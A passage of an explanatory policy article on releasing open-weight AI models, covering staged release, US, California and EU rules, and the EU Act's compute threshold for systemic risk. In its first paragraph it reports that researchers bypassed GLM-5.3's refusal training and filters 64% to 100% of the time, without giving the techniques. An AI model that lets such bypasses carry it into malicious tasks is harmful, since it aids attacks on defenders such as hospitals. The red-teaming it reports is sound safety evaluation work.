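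Two weeks may be enough to find obvious faults in a model, but it is too short for many defenders to fix the vulnerabilities the model can find. A hospital that takes 90 days to install updates would barely have started. Z.ai had also added filters and trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks, but Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic designed and reported that comparison, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

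Staged release would work better if the developer tied each stage to results. For example, it could publish the weights once maintainers had repaired most of the serious flaws the model had found, or once an equally capable model was public. But a developer under commercial pressure might set an easy target, and a rival could publish first. A delay of any length might achieve little against a biological danger that nobody can fix.

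### Rules in the United States and the European Union

No US federal law requires a developer to get permission before publishing weights. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI imposed reporting requirements on developers of advanced models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Earlier that month, the Biden administration had issued an export rule that would have required licences to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 and later encouraged open-weight development in its AI Action Plan.

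The White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Yet testing before release matters most for open models, because their developers cannot correct them afterwards. The government acted more forcefully against a closed model, Fable 5, when it ordered a stop to foreign access in June. The order worked because Anthropic could switch the model off. The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* reported that the restrictions had created an opening for Chinese competitors.

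California's law on frontier models requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, whether it publishes the weights or offers the model through a service. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers do not need the state's approval to release a model.

The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some of its requirements. Developers who publish the weights and information about the model's structure and use under a genuinely free licence do not have to prepare the technical documents that others owe to regulators and business customers. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable general-purpose models. Even if they publish the weights, developers of these models must reduce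 serious risks, report serious incidents and test the models, including by attacking them.

The Act presumes systemic risk if a developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train the model. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that this threshold is becoming a poor dividing line. GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations and scores 126 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, below the threshold, and scores 148. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it has to notice the model and justify the designation.

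The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the weights were already public, the developer could do little more than remove the official download.
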